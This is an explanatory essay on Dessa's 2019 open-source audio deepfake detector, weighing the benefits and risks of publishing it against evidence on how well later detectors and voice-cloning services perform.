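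The choice of training data made the largest difference to the results, though one very poor dataset accounted for much of that difference. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an average EER of 28.2%, with 1.8% on that dataset's own test and 44.9% on CodecFake. Training on CodecFake instead lowered the average to 22.3%. Training on HABLA, a Spanish dataset, gave 25.2%, even though most of the tests were in other languages. Detectors trained on ADD 2023, a Chinese dataset, averaged 50.8% and failed on Chinese speech too. The researchers conclude that the methods used to make the fakes matter more than the language.

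Even the best of the 96 detectors, which used wav2vec 2.0 and a simple classifier and was trained on CodecFake, had an average equal error rate (EER) of 17.2%. Error rates can also differ between women and men, which an average does not show. One detector that used wav2vec 2.0 and was trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 25.7% for women and 18.3% for men on a pooled test.

Even older detector designs improve when trained on recordings like those they will have to judge. Chandra and colleagues retrained their three detectors on 60% of the 2024 recordings and tested them on the rest. Accuracy reached 82% for RawNet2, 84% for AASIST and 86% for the detector with the pre-trained model. The best commercial detector reached 89%, but that figure may be too high because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the hardest clips. Background music, which anyone can add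 to a fake, still lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points after retraining.

Another approach, the closest to Dessa's, uses new spectrogram features. Liu and colleagues split each spectrogram into eight layers by loudness, so that loud sounds don't obscure the faint detail where generators make the most mistakes. Separate networks process the layers individually and as a sequence, and a final network combines their outputs. The researchers recorded 13 volunteers and cloned their voices with five online services, including ElevenLabs. Their detector had an average EER of 8.3%, compared with 21.8% for the best of five other detectors and 56.7% for RawNet2.

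That is one of the best results on current commercial voice cloning, but the test had only 130 fake and 104 genuine clips. The detector was also trained on four datasets, including In-the-Wild. When Liu and colleagues trained the detector on ASVspoof 2019 alone and tested it on fakes from the 2021 contest, its EER was 18.0%, slightly worse than the 16.8% of an existing detector called Trident. Better spectrogram features did not make up for the narrow range of voices and generators in the data that Dessa used.

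## Publishing a detector as a countermeasure to voice cloning

In May 2019, Dessa released audio clips made with its speech system RealTalk but kept the system private. In September, it released the code and trained model for its audio deepfake detector. It gave the same reason for both decisions, the harm that cloned voices could do. Releasing the detector is harder to defend, because forgers can also learn from it.

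### Why Dessa kept RealTalk private

Dessa engineers Hashiam Kadhim, Joe Palermo and Rayhane Mama made the Rogan clips. According to Vice's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds So Real It's Scary*, Dessa wrote that the same approach could copy anyone's voice with enough data. The company released no model, source code or dataset, but promised a technical overview within days.

Dessa also listed ways to misuse such a system. A scammer could call people in a relative's voice, an impostor could talk his way into a high-security building, and a fake recording of a politician could sway an election. Futurism's *This AI That Sounds Just Like Joe Rogan Should Terrify Us All* gives these dangers as Dessa's reason for withholding its research, model and data. The Verge's *This AI-generated Joe Rogan fake has to be heard to be believed* gives the same reason and compares the decision to OpenAI's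 earlier decision to withhold the final version of a text generator.

The reports differ on how final Dessa's decision to withhold RealTalk was. According to HotHardware's *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI*, Dessa was holding it back for the time being so the public could learn about the technology before the company decided what to do next. Dessa also put a quiz online with eight clips, some of them genuine. The writers at HotHardware and Vice, who knew they were listening for fakes, got six and seven right. More than six years later, RealTalk was still not in Ecosyste.ms' list of Dessa's public projects.

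### The case for releasing a finished detector

Dessa co-founder Ragavan Thurairatnam, who spoke of the company's responsibility to release an antidote to the Rogan voice, also told Axios he thought it "inevitable" that malicious actors would move much faster than the people trying to stop them. He called the detector a "starting point" for others to improve detection. Fraudsters had recently used fake audio to cheat a chief executive out of $240,000.

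Around the start of 2020, VentureBeat described audio deepfake detectors as "not yet abundant". It named a few, including Resemblyzer, an open-source program from Resemble, a company that also sold voice cloning.

Dessa's detector also had the advantage of being finished, so in principle a newsroom could have used it the day it was released. Google, Jigsaw and Siwei Lyu had just released video datasets, but building a detector with those would take time. Facebook, Microsoft and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, were preparing more videos and offered a prize for the best detector built with them.

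Developers can build many different detectors from one dataset, and a forger can't examine the ones they keep private. Dessa gave everyone the same detector and set no conditions on access, whereas *FaceForensics++*, the project that hosted Google's videos, asked applicants to fill in a form and sent a download link to those it accepted.

Dessa soon found that a one-time release can quickly become inadequate. Metz (2019) reports in *Internet companies prepare to fight the 'deepfake' future* that Dessa's engineers tested a video detector built with Google's dataset. It was almost perfect on Google's videos but failed more than 40% of the time on deepfakes from across the internet. The engineers fixed the problem only by rebuilding the detector using videos found online. "Unlike other problems, this one is constantly changing," Thurairatnam told Metz. The same applies to the audio detector,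 which came with a fixed set of training clips. Users could retrain it, but they had to find newer fakes themselves.

### How a published detector can help a forger

The objection to publishing a detector starts from adversarial training, a common way of building speech generators. One neural network, the generator, produces speech, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell that speech from genuine recordings. As the discriminator gets better at finding flaws, the generator learns to avoid them. Developers trained vocoders such as MelGAN this way. Dessa named its detector's network `Discriminator_Model`, though nothing in the documentation suggests that Dessa used it to train RealTalk.

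A forger can use a published detector in place of the discriminator when training a voice generator. The detector gives each generated clip a score, for example 0.9 for one that is probably fake. Because the forger has the code and the trained model, his software can calculate which small changes to the generator would have lowered the score, make them, and repeat the process with another clip. After enough rounds, the detector may classify most of the generator's clips as real. Without the code, a forger has to work by trial and error, which still requires access to the detector's verdicts.

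Training a voice generator to fool the published detector gives a forger only a limited advantage, because the training may remove only the flaws that detector measures. A different detector or an attentive listener may still detect others.

Thurairatnam accepted that a particularly determined troll could use Dessa's code in this way, but argued that the potential for better detectors outweighed the probability of misuse. Lyu was less confident and told Axios that "such code will help both but probably more for making better generators." Neither man offered measurements, and they were partly discussing different things, since Thurairatnam addressed how likely misuse is and Lyu addressed how useful the code would be to each side.

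Thurairatnam's own forecast also weakens his argument. If forgers move much faster than defenders, they can adapt to a published detector before anyone improves it. His argument works only if the release attracts enough new defenders to make up for the forgers' speed.

### Weighing the benefits against the risks

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research does more to help people who would misuse it or those who would protect others from misuse. The answer depends partly on what each side would have had anyway, the form of the release, and whether an adequate defence is possible. They warn AI researchers not to assume that their field works like software security, where publishing a flaw often favours defenders. A software company can usually fix a flaw with an update, but an update can't fix the public's vulnerability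 to fake voices.

Forgers probably gained little from Dessa's release. The ASVspoof clips were already public, and anyone able to train a generator against a detector could have used them to build a detector like Dessa's. The release did give forgers an exact copy of Dessa's model, which they could not have built themselves. That copy would have been useful if a bank or a social network had used the model to screen recordings, but none appears to have done so. Forgers may not have needed to train against it anyway, since it missed some of the fakes in its own test and similar detectors fail on newer generators.

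Defenders probably gained little too. Speech researchers had the same clips and had already built better detectors for the ASVspoof contest. Journalists and others without a detector would mostly have been unable to run Dessa's.

Other open detectors have generally been more useful than this one. Shah and Vaidya's *A Look at Open-Source Deepfake Detection* explains that fact-checkers use both open-source and proprietary tools, and gives ease of self-hosting as one reason to study the open ones. An organisation that runs a detector on its own computers does not have to send a sensitive recording to another company. Openness also lets outsiders find weaknesses. Researchers could measure how badly RawNet2 and AASIST do on recent fakes because both are public.

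Shevlane and Dafoe treat the possibility of training generators against detectors as a reason not to release detectors freely, which supports Lyu. Their argument is strongest for a detector in active use, because a forger gains something by defeating it, and applies much less to a weak baseline model that few people use.

Publishing a detector may make it easier to fool, but keeping it private also offers only limited protection. *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that every commercial and open detector tested could be evaded without access to its inner workings.

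Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss limits on where detectors can be deployed. Dessa hoped that systems like its detector would eventually become part of the infrastructure behind phones and other media, as quoted in *The company behind the fake Joe Rogan voice recording releases a tool*. The published version could check only saved files, so it could not have warned anyone during a call.

Dessa might have helped defenders more by releasing many labelled RealTalk clips while keeping the system itself private. Google had done something similar with its fake videos of hired actors. Finished clips don't help a forger much, and detectors have improved more from better training data than from better network designs. Outsiders could also have used the clips to test Dessa's detector on RealTalk. But Dessa would have needed permission from the people whose voices it cloned, and Metz notes that privacy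 and copyright often keep companies from sharing such data.

### Dessa's commercial interest

Dessa also had a business reason to publish, as Axios pointed out at the launch. Users had to install the company's Atlas platform before they could set up the detector.

The detector's instructions are part of the Atlas documentation and partly advertise the platform. Dessa explains in them how to check a recording, but also says that Atlas makes it "super easy" to search for better settings, and ends with pictures of the Atlas dashboard. Dessa's other public projects include two Atlas tutorials, one on training an image-segmentation model and one that demonstrates the platform on a standard set of small pictures.

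Thurairatnam may still have been sincere about the antidote, but that aim conflicted with promoting Atlas. A developer considering Atlas would have wanted to see it run experiments, while someone with a suspicious recording would have wanted as few steps as possible. A trained network can check a clip without an experiment-management platform, so by requiring Atlas, Dessa made the detector less practical for checking recordings, though a better demonstration of its product.

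### What the release achieved

Dessa published the code on GitHub, where users can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. On 14 November 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 328 stars and 84 forks for the audio detector, and the most recent upload was more than a year old.

For comparison, Dessa's video detector had 437 stars and 173 forks, and Atlas had 284 stars and 43 forks, although those counts were about seven months older. The audio detector seems to have attracted somewhat more interest than Atlas, the platform it helped to promote. Stars and forks are a poor measure of use, because people can bookmark or copy a project without running it. The counts also don't show whether any of the 84 forks led to a better detector.

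Citations would be stronger evidence that Dessa had given other researchers a starting point. Khochare, Joshi and colleagues also used temporal convolution on spectrograms in *A Deep Learning Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2021), but they trained their network on Fake or Real, a dataset of text-to-speech fakes, instead of ASVspoof.

Firc, Malinka and Hanáček (2024), of Brno University of Technology, then extended that work in *Deepfake Speech Detection*. They paired the same kind of network with each of seven types of spectrogram and included ASVspoof 2019 LA among their training datasets. All seven versions did poorly on unfamiliar datasets, with equal error rates of 46% to 49%.

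Firc and colleagues in Brno credit the idea of detecting fake speech from spectrogram images to Ricardo Reimao, who wrote a master's thesis on it at York University in Toronto in 2019. They credit Khochare and colleagues with extending it to temporal convolution. None of the Brno paper's 45 references is to Dessa, although Dessa had released a detector of this kind two years before Khochare's paper. The similarity alone is not evidence of influence, because temporal convolutional networks were already used for other tasks. One work cited in the Brno paper had applied them to recognising actions in video in 2017.

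### Dessa's forecast about voice cloning

Dessa's prediction about voice cloning has held up better than its detector. In May 2019, The Verge reported, the company wrote that systems like RealTalk still required technical expertise, ingenuity, computing power and data. It expected that within a few years, or even sooner, a few seconds of audio would be enough to make a lifelike copy of anyone's voice. Rogan's voice had been unusually easy to copy because RealTalk could be trained on nearly 1,300 episodes of his podcast.

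The amount of speech needed to clone a voice varied widely at the time. According to Vice, a system that made the psychologist Jordan Peterson appear to rap like Eminem needed at least six hours of recordings. According to VentureBeat, commercial services from Lyrebird and Resemble needed minutes, while a research system from the Chinese company Baidu could copy a voice from 3.7 seconds. Cloning from a few seconds of speech was therefore already possible when Dessa made its forecast, and the bolder part of the forecast was that the results would be lifelike.

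By 2025 this had largely come true. That year, Müller and colleagues wrote that services such as ElevenLabs, Resemble AI and Respeecher could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. The amount of audio Resemble needed had thus fallen from minutes to seconds in about five years. Its customers also don't need to build a model, so they can do without most of the expertise that Dessa had considered necessary. These requirements are unlikely to have risen again in 2026. Some developers have been more cautious about access. OpenAI described Voice Engine, which works from a 15-second sample, but did not make it widely available at the time.

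People have continued to clone Rogan's voice. In April 2025 a recording circulated online in which he seemed to insult Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong. Tariq (2025), in *AI-generated Joe Rogan voice attacking Foreign Minister Penny Wong shared online*, identified it as a deepfake and noted that the original video was labeled "AI-generated". Checking the source of a recording can show that it is fake even when a detector can't.

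Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that filtering out fakes can restore trust in recordings. In an interview with Scientific American, he argued for new liability rules and for action against the choke points that make digital deception cheap and profitable.
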